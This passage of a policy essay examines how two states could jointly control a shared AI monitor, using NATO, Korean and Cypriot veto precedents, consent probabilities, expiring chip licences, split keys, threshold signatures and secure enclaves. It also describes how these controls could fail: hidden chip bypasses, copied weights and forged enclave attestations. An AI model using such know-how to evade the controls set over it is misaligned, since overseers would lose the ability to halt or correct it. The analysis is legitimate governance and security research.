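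Fox gives a less dramatic version, in which Jackson did not exactly refuse but told Clark that the national commanders were playing their red cards, first the French, then the Americans and finally the British. Clark asked Admiral James Ellis, the American head of NATO's southern command, for his helicopters, and Ellis referred the request to Washington. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, consulted his British counterpart, General Sir Charles Guthrie, and they decided not to back Clark's plan.

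Fox quotes a member of Jackson's staff, who had an interest in making the episode look like normal procedure. But Clark himself later called the episode "the kind of policy disagreement that occurs all the time" and mainly regretted that the press had found out. Shelton told a Senate committee that Jackson's actions were "troubling", although by Fox's account he had supported Jackson at the time.

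Although Clark was an American general, he could not get American helicopters because his NATO post gave him no power to override Washington. His order was open to challenge under NATO's rules because the governments had approved a peacekeeping deployment, not a confrontation with Russian troops. The vetoes worked because Jackson and Ellis could see this themselves and could call superiors at home. The downside of the refusals was that the Russians held the airfield when Jackson arrived, and he had to brief reporters on the runway in the rain.

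Governments had used vetoes during the bombing as well. NATO needed its members' agreement, and France in particular objected to some targets in Belgrade, including bridges. But American planners ran their stealth aircraft and cruise missile missions through a separate national channel, and most allies did not see those orders in advance. The French defence ministry complained in November 1999 that the United States had conducted part of the campaign outside NATO's procedures. An ally could keep its own aircraft away from a target and block NATO's approval, but it could not veto a mission it did not know about.

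National approval of air strikes has since become more organised. In US-led operations, a central headquarters assigns targets to jets from several countries, but a country's red-card team must approve a target before that country's jet may strike it, according to *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Saugmann, 2019). A Utrecht University summary of their work adds that legal and intelligence experts support the officer who holds the red card. They consider whether their country is allowed to strike the target, wants to, and has suitable means.

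### Caveats in Afghanistan

NATO's war in Afghanistan brought many more such restrictions. Saideman and Auerswald, who interviewed about 85 officials and officers, cite estimates of between 50 and 80 known caveats on the forces there. Nobody knew how many unwritten ones existed. Some became known only when a contingent declined a commander's request. Others were "soft caveats", which units imposed on themselves because they feared a political backlash at home.

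Canada had both tight and loose rules at different times. In 2002 its commanders needed advance approval for any mission that might cause collateral damage, so in practice they phoned home whenever the battle group left its base. In 2004 Ottawa sometimes took 24 hours or more to reply, and the Canadian general leading NATO's effort in Kabul occasionally had to find other troops while he waited. When another Canadian, General Rick Hillier, commanded the whole NATO force, he had little influence over Canadian soldiers. A Canadian colonel led them, and Hillier had to call Ottawa if he wanted to overrule the colonel. He often used more flexible contingents from other countries instead.

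Hillier became head of the Canadian forces in 2005 and loosened the rules. A later Canadian commander in Afghanistan told Saideman and Auerswald that everything he did there was "notification, not approval". Canada kept its legal right to refuse, but its commander no longer had to wait for permission.

Saideman and Auerswald trace the differences between countries to their governments. When several parties must agree to send troops, the reluctant ones demand conditions. A president or a single ruling party can more easily leave decisions to the military, though some leaders choose not to. Their classification of countries with more than 500 troops in Afghanistan broadly fits this explanation:

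| Type of government | Loose caveats | Medium caveats | Tight caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Denmark | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey |
| President or single party | Poland, United Kingdom, United States | Australia, Canada, France | Romania, Spain |

Several countries do not fit the pattern neatly. Turkey and Australia changed from coalition to single-party government, and Canada had a minority government for most of the period. Canada and France later moved from medium to loose caveats. The pattern among coalitions is still fairly strong, and the pair found a similar difference in a 2014 book that drew on more than 250 interviews, according to Carleton University's page on *NATO in Afghanistan*. Similarly, a state that needs the consent of several parties or ministries to join a shared AI system will probably bring more conditions, and those conditions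 will be hard to change later.

### What would an AI system lose or keep?

The Korean method of giving guidance would suit a joint AI system well. The two governments could require agreement on any new guidance and let the system continue under the old guidance while they argued. The American general in Korea holds three commands and has a career that depends on Washington, whereas the data-centre monitor from the earlier example could have a single role and would have no career. But everyone in Seoul knows that the general is American and can allow for it, while B's officials would have no such warning if A's engineers had trained the monitor to favour A.

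A state would find it much harder to withdraw its share of a jointly controlled AI system than to take its forces back from a joint command. South Korea can withhold its divisions from the CFC and the American divisions will still be usable, but a single AI model can't be divided between states A and B. Each state can lend and recall only what surrounds the model, such as its data, its inspectors and the staff who carry out orders. If only a state's own staff could suspend training runs in its centres, that state would keep something like a red card. It could also protect a forbidden run by refusing a justified order to suspend it, although the other state could at least see the refusal if the system sent both governments a record of every order.

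The Pristina vetoes worked because Jackson and Ellis each received an order, recognised that it went beyond the agreed mission and checked with someone else. If the AI monitor could cut the power to a data centre itself, no officer would be there to question a bad instruction before it took effect. Developers might train the model to refuse such instructions, but both states would then have to trust that training. Keeping people involved preserves the veto only if they have time to use it, and Ottawa's 24-hour replies would be too slow for a system that had to act within minutes.

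Written caveats would probably carry over to software better than unwritten ones, because the two states could put a rule such as "do not inspect this military site" into the monitor and test whether the monitor applied it. Commanders usually discover an unwritten caveat in a human contingent when the troops decline a mission, but the two states might never discover one hidden in a model. Hillier could also work around a restricted contingent by using another country's troops, while two states sharing one system would have no substitute for it.

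Joint ownership would leave the parallel national chain of command in place. State A would still have its own AI systems, as the United States had its own stealth bombers over Kosovo, and State B could not veto what they did. The more often B used its veto over the joint system, the more reason A would have to use its own systems instead. B would also need a way to tell which system had issued an order, because an order from A's national system could pass for a joint decision, as American staff work in Korea sometimes passed for the CFC's.

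## Which decisions should need both states, and which only one?

The Combined Forces Command in Korea takes new guidance only when both governments agree, and follows its old guidance until they do. The owners of a joint AI system would have to decide whether one state or both must approve each kind of decision about it: starting it, letting it act, keeping it in service, changing its rules and stopping it. Requiring both states to approve protects each from misuse by the other, but causes delay and deadlock. Letting either state approve alone is faster but easier to abuse.

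### What a second signature costs

Suppose the data-centre monitor from the earlier example sends states A and B an order that both ought to approve, and each does so in time with probability 0.95. Under joint consent, both must approve it in time, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Under single-state authority, the order fails only if both miss the deadline, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so the order succeeds 99.75% of the time.

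Now suppose both states ought to refuse the order, and each wrongly approves it with probability 0.01. If both must consent, the order goes through only when both make the mistake, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01. If either state can approve it alone, one mistake is enough, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99.

| | Joint consent | Single-state authority |
|---|---|---|
| A proper order goes through in time | 90.25% | 99.75% |
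| An improper order goes through | 0.01% | 1.99% |

Which rule does less harm depends on how common improper requests are and how much damage they do. At these rates, if half of all requests are improper, joint consent is better once a wrong approval does about five times as much harm as a missed one. If only one request in a hundred is improper, a wrong approval has to do about 475 times as much harm. The chance of a delay also rises with the number of approvals needed. If the monitor needed ten approvals in a day, the chance that all ten would arrive in time is about 36% under joint consent and 97.5% under single-state authority.

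These figures all assume that one state's mistake or delay makes the other's no more likely. That assumption fails if officials in both capitals rely on the same AI's report. Suppose the report makes 8 in every 1,000 improper orders look proper, and both governments approve them. Each government also makes a few separate mistakes, which bring its total error rate to 1%. Joint consent now lets through about 0.8% of improper orders, eighty times as many as when the mistakes were independent. If every mistake came from the report, both rules would let through 1%, and the second signature would add no protection.

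The danger is greatest if the monitor writes the report about the orders it has been given, because a state that had redirected the monitor could also shape the report the other government reads. To benefit from two approvals, B would need its own analysts and its own access to the underlying data.

Missed deadlines can also share a cause, such as a broken communications link. If the two states always missed deadlines together, both rules would succeed 95% of the time. A government that gains from delay does not miss deadlines at random, so a 95% average would be a poor guide to the disputes that matter most.

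### Five decisions in the A and B example

| Decision | If both must agree | If either may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | A can keep a finished monitor out of service | A can launch a version B has not inspected |
| Acting | B can block the suspension of its own training run | A can suspend B's runs as it likes |
| Continuing | The monitor lapses unless both renew it | A can keep it running over B's objection |
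| Changing the rules | An urgent repair waits for the slower government | A can exempt its own centres |
| Stopping | A state caught cheating can refuse a halt | Either can end monitoring without good cause |

Both states should have to approve the monitor's first start. Waiting would do little harm compared with what B would risk by letting A launch a version that B had not checked. The rule for restarting after a halt is harder to choose. If either state could restart the monitor alone, A could undo B's halt within minutes, but if both had to agree, a brief halt could become permanent. The states could require whichever one called the halt to renew it publicly every few days, so that it could not pass off a long shutdown as a short precaution.

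Both states should approve the rules in advance and let the monitor suspend, without a new vote, any run that breaks them. This is better than requiring joint consent for each order, which can protect a state that cheats, or letting one state give orders alone, which invites abuse. Both states would still have to consent to orders outside those rules and to orders that nobody could reverse, such as erasing a trained model.

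The owners cannot choose the rule for continuing the monitor separately from the rule for stopping it. If both states must agree to continue, either can stop it by refusing. If either can keep it running, both must agree to stop it. Likewise, if a licence from either government is enough to permit a training run, the run is forbidden only if both refuse.

An earlier section argued that either state should be able to stop the whole system. The difficulty is making a halt work on machines in the other state's territory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block a stop signal. The only reliable remote off switch is therefore a licence that expires unless the issuing authority renews it.

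An expiring licence, however, also shuts the monitor down if either state simply fails to renew on time. If the licence lasted a month and each state renewed on time with probability 0.95, the monitor would have only a 29% chance of running for a year without an accidental shutdown. At 0.999, the chance would be about 98%. Long notice periods and backup officials would therefore matter a great deal.

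Rule changes are rare, and a bad one could redirect the whole system, so they are the clearest case for requiring both states' consent. Even a change that applies equally to both states may hurt only one, for example if it slows a type of chip that mainly B uses. The main objection is that joint consent could delay urgent repairs. To reduce the delay, the states could sign a stricter emergency version of the rules in advance and let either state switch to it.

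### How to update rules that several states share

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for joint changes. It proposes that AI chips contain a small security processor that checks what the chip is doing and can refuse computations that break agreed rules. Several states would control those rules, and changing them would require signatures from states called "approvers". A signature is a cryptographic code that only the signing state can produce and that the chip can check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes its mechanisms for such chips as rough sketches that may not all prove feasible.

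In the basic version, an update would work as follows:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores in each chip the information it needs to recognise the approvers' signatures.
2. The approvers agree on a new version of the rules, and all of them sign it. The chip rejects any version that lacks a signature.
3. Each version states its own lifetime, perhaps three months, and a clock inside the chip measures it.
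4. Before that time runs out, the chip's user installs the next version. Otherwise the chip locks.
5. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current one.

The unanimity rule makes it hard for one group of states to turn the chips against another. It also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be. Expiry keeps users from holding on to old rules to avoid stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month at first, so that engineers can repair early faults quickly, and longer ones as the software becomes more stable. Extensions prevent a single approver from shutting down everyone's chips by withholding its signature.

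*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a chip that accepts an update once it has valid signatures from k of n authorised signers. The threshold, k, can differ between types of change, so a small adjustment within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system. An update can also change the threshold or the list of signers. If B signed a long update without noticing a line that reduced k from two to one, A would not need B's signature for the next update.

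A chip whose rules have expired could revert to a restrictive fallback set instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare this set to a bill of rights. These rules might permit any computation on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, and some larger tasks that the approvers had certified as safe, such as running a particular finished model. Disagreement would do less damage, and a separate power to extend the rules might be unnecessary. But nobody could reliably force users to update the fallback rules, so a loophole in them could last as long as the chips. Aarne and Petrie think such rules would be very difficult to build into early versions.

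Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only loosen. The first version might forbid all computation above a moderate size, and later versions would add exceptions. Users would have no reason to fear that a future update would impose abusive demands, and would adopt each new version voluntarily because it allowed them more. But the approvers could not tighten the rules if they found a mistake in the first version or a new danger. For example, more efficient training methods could make computations below the original limit dangerous.

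The scheme also has to prevent an approver from supporting two conflicting versions at once. Suppose all the approvers sign stricter rules, but one of them secretly signs an extension of the old version and uses it in some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot know that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies:

- They could require more signatures for an extension, which makes secret extensions harder but gives a small group more power to block open ones.
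- Chips could report which version they are running and refuse to go back to an earlier one. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes the usual method, a counter in the chip that records the oldest version it may run and never goes down. A state could still claim that some chips had gone missing in transit and run them in a hidden centre.
- Each approver could keep its signing key inside a secure device that numbers or dates everything it signs and refuses to sign a conflicting version. How to build this is still a research question.

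### What changes with only two approvers

With two approvers, a majority means both. The same two governments that failed to agree on new rules must then agree to extend the old ones. If A refuses, the rules expire and every chip under the scheme locks or falls back to restricted use. A could refuse to sign unless it gets a higher size limit in its own centres. Letting the rules expire would lock A's own chips too, but this would hurt A less if it has other chips outside the scheme.

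Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which an approver has secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips. It could then refuse every update and extension, disabling its rivals' chips while its own kept working.

If one signature is enough for an extension, neither state can force a shutdown, but either can preserve the old rules indefinitely. Suppose B discovers that the monitor misses training runs that A has split into small pieces. B proposes a repair, but A refuses to sign it and extends the faulty version every three months. A could veto the repair under either rule, but if extensions needed both signatures, B could respond by letting the old rules expire. Requiring both signatures would also prevent secret extensions, which a single-signature rule makes easy again.

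Either state might be allowed to extend the current rules once, for thirty days, with notice to both governments. That would prevent a late signature from shutting everything down and give negotiators more time. It would only postpone the question of what should happen if they still disagreed when the extension ended.

### Why no default is neutral

Halting the monitor by default during a dispute can favor one state, even though both lose the same service. If only A wants to train a forbidden model, a halt helps A, which then has good reason to create a dispute.

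Keeping the monitor running under its old rules favours whichever state those rules suit, such as one that has found a loophole or one whose centres fall below the size limit. A strict fallback that suspended all large training runs would hurt the state that was ahead in AI or depended more on new models, while a permissive one would help it. Tossing a coin would not be neutral in practice either, since a state with little to lose could keep starting disputes until it won one.

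The effect of expiry also depends on which chips it disables. Aarne and Petrie designed their scheme mainly for the chips that do AI work, and training stops when those lock. If A and B used it only for the computers that run the monitor, expiry would stop the monitoring while the training centres could keep operating.

Chips in both countries' large centres could be made to require a regular signal from the monitor to continue training. Halting the monitor would then suspend declared training as well, so A would gain much less from calling a halt. A would still gain if it had a secret centre. Each state could also shut down the other's AI research by stopping the monitor. Aarne and Petrie consider whether such a veto might be desirable, on the grounds that dangerous AI development should have the consent of every major state. They think the veto would be easier to accept if it covered only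 research chips, and chips running finished models could carry on under fallback rules.

Their model of two rival states helps to show what a halt is worth to a cheater. It gives continued cooperation a value of 1 and winning an AI race a value of U. D is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and P is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. Losing counts as zero, the same as catastrophe. Cooperation is stable if

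U × (1 − D) × P < 1.

With U at 1.5 and D at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if P is above about 0.74. If B notices a halt, it can resume its own training at once, which should keep A's chance closer to even, while undetected cheating gives A a longer head start. The threshold depends heavily on how much a state wants to win, and falls to about 0.56 with U at 2. The model also treats conquest by a rival as no better than human extinction. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is unrealistic, and it makes cheating look less tempting than it might be.

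Every default favours someone, so A and B would do better to choose a default for each decision, based on which mistake would be easier to repair. A proposed rule change should fail if either state is silent, because they can propose it again. A suspected forbidden run should pause for a short, fixed period while they investigate, because they could resume it later but could not undo the release of a dangerous model. If the run was A's and proved harmless, the pause would still favour B, which is a reason to keep it short and compensate A for the lost time.

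### Paired vetoes in Cyprus

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960, its constitution gave each of its two main communities a veto. The Greek Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president, Fazil Küçük, could each veto laws and cabinet decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Laws on taxes, municipalities and elections needed separate majorities among the 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members of parliament. Allocating seats in proportion to population would have given a split of 40 to 10, according to Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*.

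The constitution of Cyprus (*Cyprus > Constitution*) set different defaults for different decisions. A cabinet decision took effect unless one of the leaders objected within four days. If the leaders disagreed over whether to spare a condemned prisoner whose victim came from the other community, the prisoner was spared. If parliament had not passed a budget, it could authorise essential spending for a month at a time, up to two months. But existing laws on taxes and municipalities were due to expire, and both communities had to agree to replace or extend them.

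Each community used this in turn. In 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members voted against extending the tax law, which left the republic without one for four years, according to the Cyprus House of Representatives' *Historical review*. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution* describes the vote as a protest at the government's failure to implement the constitution. The provision at issue reserved 30% of public service posts for Turkish Cypriots, as Papastylianos explains in *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown*. Each community ended up taxing its own members.

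The Greek Cypriots did much the same with the municipalities. The constitution promised separate Turkish municipalities in the five largest towns, which Greek Cypriots feared would lead to the island's partition. In December 1962 the Turkish Cypriot side accepted a one-year trial of joint councils, an apparent breakthrough, but then withdrew its support. A week after that acceptance, the Greek Cypriot legislators voted down a one-year extension of the old law, so Cyprus had no legal municipalities from 1 January 1963. The cabinet appointed boards to run the towns, while the Turkish Cypriots' own chamber passed a law to keep their municipalities going. In April the Supreme Constitutional Court annulled both measures, and the deadlock continued.

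A veto over the army had a different result. In August 1961 the cabinet voted seven to three for a single army with mixed units, but Küçük wanted separate units and vetoed it. The default was no national army, and paramilitary groups formed in each community, as Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown* recounts.

In November 1963 Makarios proposed abolishing both leaders' vetoes and the separate majorities. Violence broke out the following month and had killed 136 Turkish Cypriots and 30 Greek Cypriots by 1 January. Turkish Cypriot officials left the state's institutions, and joint government collapsed.

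Many scholars blame the constitution's design. The constitution gave each side vetoes but included no way to settle a deadlock and no reward for cooperating. The court could rule an action unlawful but could not make politicians agree on a new law. Others stress that outsiders imposed the constitution. The Greek and Turkish governments negotiated its main features in Zurich without Cypriot representatives, and its basic articles could never be amended. Faustmann notes that before independence the communities had made only temporary arrangements on some controversial issues and soon disputed them.

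Papastylianos accepts that constitutional design and outside pressure mattered, but thinks explanations based on them leave out how the two communities understood the constitution. Greek Cypriots saw it as something forced on them, while Turkish Cypriots saw the same provisions as their protection against the majority. Each therefore regarded the other's demands as an attack on the settlement. In *The role of "smallness" in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963* (2026), Papastylianos adds that Cyprus had few organised political parties to moderate the conflict and little independence from larger powers.

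The constitution's design explains well how the crisis unfolded. Because some laws expired, each community could gain leverage by refusing to renew them, and each did so when the resulting gap seemed to hurt the other side more. The design explains less well why they wanted to use that leverage. A better procedure might not have saved the constitution, since the two communities disagreed about what kind of state they were running. A and B would be in a better position because they could go back to separate monitors, while the Cypriots had to share an island.

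Papastylianos suggests that the constitution could have let the neutral presidents of the country's two highest courts decide the municipal question together, an idea the communities had once agreed on in negotiations. A and B might appoint an outside arbitrator in the same way. But a ruling is effective only if the side that controls the machinery obeys it. During the tax dispute, the Cypriot foreign minister told American diplomats that Makarios could not let the Turkish Cypriots use their veto to obstruct the working of the state, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Cyprus to the Department of State*. The host state of a joint AI system could use the same argument to justify keeping the computers running after its partner had withdrawn consent.

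## Can cryptography make one state's key useless without the other's?

A host state could keep a joint AI system running after its partner withdrew consent, unless the system needed something that only the partner could supply. Cryptography can create that dependence in two ways. The states can split the key to the model weights so that each part is useless alone, and they can build equipment that rejects any order or update not signed by both. But the split key doesn't control what happens to the weights after both states have unlocked them.

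### Splitting a key in two

Suppose the key that unlocks the monitor's weights is the four-bit number 1011. State A's share is a random number, 0110, which A could get by tossing a coin four times. State B's share has a 0 in each position where the key and A's share match, and a 1 where they differ.

| | First bit | Second bit | Third bit | Fourth bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
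| A's share | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B's share | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing the two shares in the same way restores the key, 1011.

B can learn nothing about the key from its share alone. For each of the 16 possible four-bit keys, there is exactly one share A could hold that would produce it. A's share is random, so all 16 keys remain equally likely. A can learn nothing from its own share either, because the coin tosses that produced it had nothing to do with the key. Cutting the key in half would be much less secure. If A held the first two bits and B the last two, each would have only four possibilities to try.

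Real keys are often 256 bits long, but the reasoning is the same, and faster computers don't weaken it.

Splitting a key still carries practical risks. Whoever chooses a key and splits it knows the whole key, so neither state should do this alone. Instead, each could generate a random share, and the two shares together would determine the key. The states shouldn't show each other their shares. If A went first, B could work out the key, reply with a false share and become the only state able to unlock the weights. Both shares should go into a machine that neither state controls alone. If B loses the only copy of its share, nobody can recover the key.

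A threshold scheme extends the idea to N holders, any T of whom can restore the secret while a smaller group learns nothing. The standard method, published by Adi Shamir in 1979, hides the secret in a curve, which is a straight line when T is two. For example, the key 1011 is 11 in decimal. With a random slope of 5 and arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 17, the line 11 + 5x gives 16, 4 and 9 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Three holders receive one value each. The first two can find the slope by subtracting 16 from 4, which gives −12, equivalent to 5 because adding 17 doesn't change the remainder. Subtracting 5 from 16 then gives the value at x = 0, which is the key, 11. One value alone does not narrow down the secret, because every possible secret has a line that passes through that value.

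If each state wants a veto, using the key must require both states' shares, so T and N must both be two. If a neutral party held a third share and any two were enough, A and the neutral party could use the key without B. Threshold schemes are more useful within each government. A could divide its share among five officials so that any three could restore it. No single official could then leak the share, and a fire in one ministry would not destroy it.

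### Signing together

Splitting works for secrets, but an update or an order needs a signature. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The simplest way to require joint consent is to have A and B sign separately and the equipment check both signatures. This needs no new cryptography, and engineers from either state can easily inspect it.

When equipment accepts only one signature, A and B can produce it together, using shares of a private key that neither holds in full. This is an example of a threshold scheme, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as one in which several parties carry out an operation such as signing while the private key stays divided among them.

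In a simplified example, the private key is 11, of which state A holds 7 and state B holds 4. To sign a message, each state picks a fresh random number, say 20 for A and 13 for B, and both derive a third number from the message, say 3.

1. A calculates 20 + 3 × 7 and sends 41.
2. B calculates 13 + 3 × 4 and sends 25.
3. Together these make 66, which is what a single signer with the key 11 and the random number 33 would have produced.

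The random numbers hide the shares. Real schemes use far larger numbers and add steps that prevent one signer from choosing its random number after seeing the other's.

Joint signing is harder with ML-DSA, the main American standard for signatures that should withstand quantum computers. An ML-DSA signer has to discard some attempts because they would reveal information about the private key. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) explains that this test depends on the private key, so parties who hold only shares of it must exchange several rounds of messages to perform the test. Their scheme does much of that work before the message to be signed arrives. But the version that needs no special hardware requires at least 2T − 1 parties, most of them honest. When T is two, that means three parties, so A and B could not use it alone.

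The other version allows any number of parties but relies on a secure enclave. It also needs a new key after about 16,000 signatures, which a monitor issuing 300 orders a day would reach in less than two months. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (2026) suits two states better. It supports up to six parties, with an average of less than a megabyte of messages per party, and ordinary ML-DSA software accepts the signatures it produces.

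None of these joint methods is a standard yet. By mid-October 2026 NIST had collected 60 preliminary proposals for threshold schemes and related tools, including several for ML-DSA, and was still preparing to receive the full submissions. For A and B, two separate signatures would be safer wherever the equipment can check both.

### Weights, updates and orders

To protect the weights, A and B would encrypt them and split the key. The host state could copy the encrypted file but not read it. The key shares have perfect secrecy, but the encrypted file doesn't, because enough computing power could in principle break the cipher. The states could avoid this weakness by splitting the weights themselves. A would store a random file as long as the weights, and B would store a file recording which bits of the two differ. For a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, each state would need only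 16 gigabytes of storage.

An update does not have to be secret, but both states have to approve the same file. They would therefore sign its digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, along with a version number and an expiry date. B's signature protects B only if B knows what it is signing. If the update is ordinary software, B can read the source code, build its own copy of the program and compare fingerprints. If the update is a new set of weights, B can use the fingerprint to confirm that both states have the same model, but not that A trained it honestly.

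A signed order for a single action, such as suspending one training run, should name the data centre and carry a time limit and a serial number. Otherwise A could reuse Monday's order, with B's signature on it, on Tuesday. The equipment that carries out the order has to check both signatures, because a check inside the monitor would not stop a forged order sent directly to the centre. Even then, A's engineers could cut the power in A's own centre without any signature.

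A valid signature proves only that the key was used. If B's officials grew tired of approving hundreds of orders and let a computer sign whatever the monitor proposed, B would still hold its key but would have given up its veto in practice.

### After the weights are open

Running a model in the usual way requires holding its weights in memory in readable form. Whoever controls the machine may then be able to copy them, and the copy will run without either state's share. B can refuse to unlock the weights after the next restart, but this won't affect a copy A has already made. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes encrypted weights that two-thirds of the founding states must agree to unlock, "if technically feasible". That scheme would face the same problem.

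Protecting the monitor's weights is harder than securing American bombs with coded locks, because an exploded bomb left nothing to steal, whereas the weights would stay in memory for months. A and B therefore need a way to use the weights without letting the host read them. They could divide the computation so that no machine ever has all the weights, or put the weights inside a chip designed to prevent its operator from reading them.

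### Computing on weights that nobody can see

In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their secret data. Suppose one of the monitor's weights is 7, and the states keep only the last two digits of every number. State A holds 62 and State B holds 45, which add up to 107, or 07. Neither state sees the 7, but they can still multiply it by an input of 3. A calculates 186 and keeps 86, while B calculates 135 and keeps 35. Their results add up to 121, or 21, which is 7 × 3.

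The multiplication was easy because both states knew the input. When both numbers are secret, the states have to exchange messages for every multiplication. A language model also contains many steps that are not simple sums and products, and these account for much of the computation and communication.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure AI services, describes a system called PUMA as the first to run a model with 7 billion weights in this way. It needed about five minutes for each token, a word or part of a word, so a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. PUMA was designed for three parties that all follow the procedure, even if they try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. Two rival states could hardly rely on each other to do so. Another system, BumbleBee, has run a model of the same size with two parties. According to the survey, most tests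 still use much smaller models, and delays remain orders of magnitude longer than in ordinary computation.

Slow networks are only part of the reason. *Federated Inference* (2026) ran the largest of three simple neural networks on one machine, with no other party taking part. An ordinary calculation took 0.4 milliseconds and the secure version took 74.8, nearly 190 times as long. Faster methods are appearing. *FuseFSS* (2026) used one graphics chip per party to run BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model, and cut the time by about a quarter compared with Sigma, the best earlier system of its type. It needs new cryptographic material for each run.

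Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. Recent work has applied it to Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, which processed a 128-token input through all the model's layers on a single graphics chip. *Cerium* (2025) spread similar work over up to eight chips. Both systems hide the user's question from the company running the model, but the company's server can read the weights. A and B need to hide the weights, so they would have to encrypt those as well, which adds computation, and split the key that decrypts the answers.

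Slow computation might be less of a problem for a monitor than for a chatbot. At PUMA's speed, a daily one-token verdict on each of 50 data centres would take a little over four hours in total, provided the monitor's input reports were short. A model much larger than 7 billion weights, or one that had to reason at length before answering, would take far longer. Multiparty computation would also let either state halt the system by switching off its own machines.

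### Trusting a chip instead

A secure enclave avoids most of this delay. The chip decrypts the weights in a protected area and works on them there at close to normal speed. Attestation tells each state what the enclave is running before it releases its share of the key:

1. The chip loads the agreed software and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a private key that the manufacturer placed in the chip.
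3. A and B each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they approved.
4. Each sends its share to the enclave through an encrypted connection that only the enclave can read.
5. The enclave combines the shares and unlocks the weights.

Neither state ever sees the other's share, and if A changes the software, the fingerprint changes and B can refuse to send its share.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tested an attested model shared by several parties. With models of 7 to 9 billion weights, a query took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds, or 10.5 to 11.8 seconds when the answer was checked for leaks of private information. Fingerprinting the model took about a minute and was done only once. Even with the leak check, a query finished much sooner than PUMA could produce one token, although the two systems did different tasks on different machines. *SecureInfer*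 (2025) split the work between an enclave and an ordinary graphics chip and came close to the chip's normal speed. The two states would have to examine such a design carefully, because the host can read any unprotected data that reaches the graphics chip.

This speed depends on trusting the chip, which the host state's engineers can physically access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment, they extracted secret keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD processors, including keys that let them produce false attestations. B could then receive a certificate that passes verification for an enclave that does not exist, and send its share directly to A. Intel and AMD do not intend their enclaves to resist physical attacks of this kind.

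That exclusion may be reasonable for a company renting computers from a cloud provider it broadly trusts. It suits a joint system poorly, because the host state could have years of access and a national laboratory to help. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial security designs usually assume weaker attackers, and that engineers cannot verify physical defences as formally as software. Secretly training a forbidden model would require tampering with many chips, but stealing a finished model might require tampering with only one chip. They propose that rival blocs design new protective enclosures together and justify each choice, so that neither could easily hide a weakness. Even with a well-designed enclosure, the question of who made the chip inside would remain.

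A and B could use an enclave for routine work and multiparty computation for a small, especially sensitive model. They could also put the enclave in a room that both states guard, so that tampering would at least require getting past B's guards. A similar precaution was used with the Thor missiles, where an officer was stationed beside the machine.

### What AI found in 2026

No discovery in mathematics can weaken the split key, because each share contains no information about the secret. Most signatures lack this guarantee because they depend on hardness assumptions, beliefs that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. Cryptographers can often prove that forging a signature would require solving such a problem, but Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, notes that how hard the problem is remains an open question. AI systems made progress on several of these problems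 in 2026.

In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a new signature standard. A Claude model found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work to recover a key for the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the standards process, although Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports that one of them, Léo Ducas, said the attack had not completely broken it. NIST still lists a proposal for joint HAWK signatures, with a write-up from September.

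The same model improved an attack on AES, the cipher A and B would probably use to encrypt the weights. The attack works on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling and is impractical even there, so it does not endanger the encrypted file.

ML-DSA has held up so far. At the end of November, Anthropic published a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematical problems behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, a related standard for setting up encrypted connections. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

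The security of older signature schemes is less certain. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing discoveries by AI companies. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that there was no immediate threat to the public.

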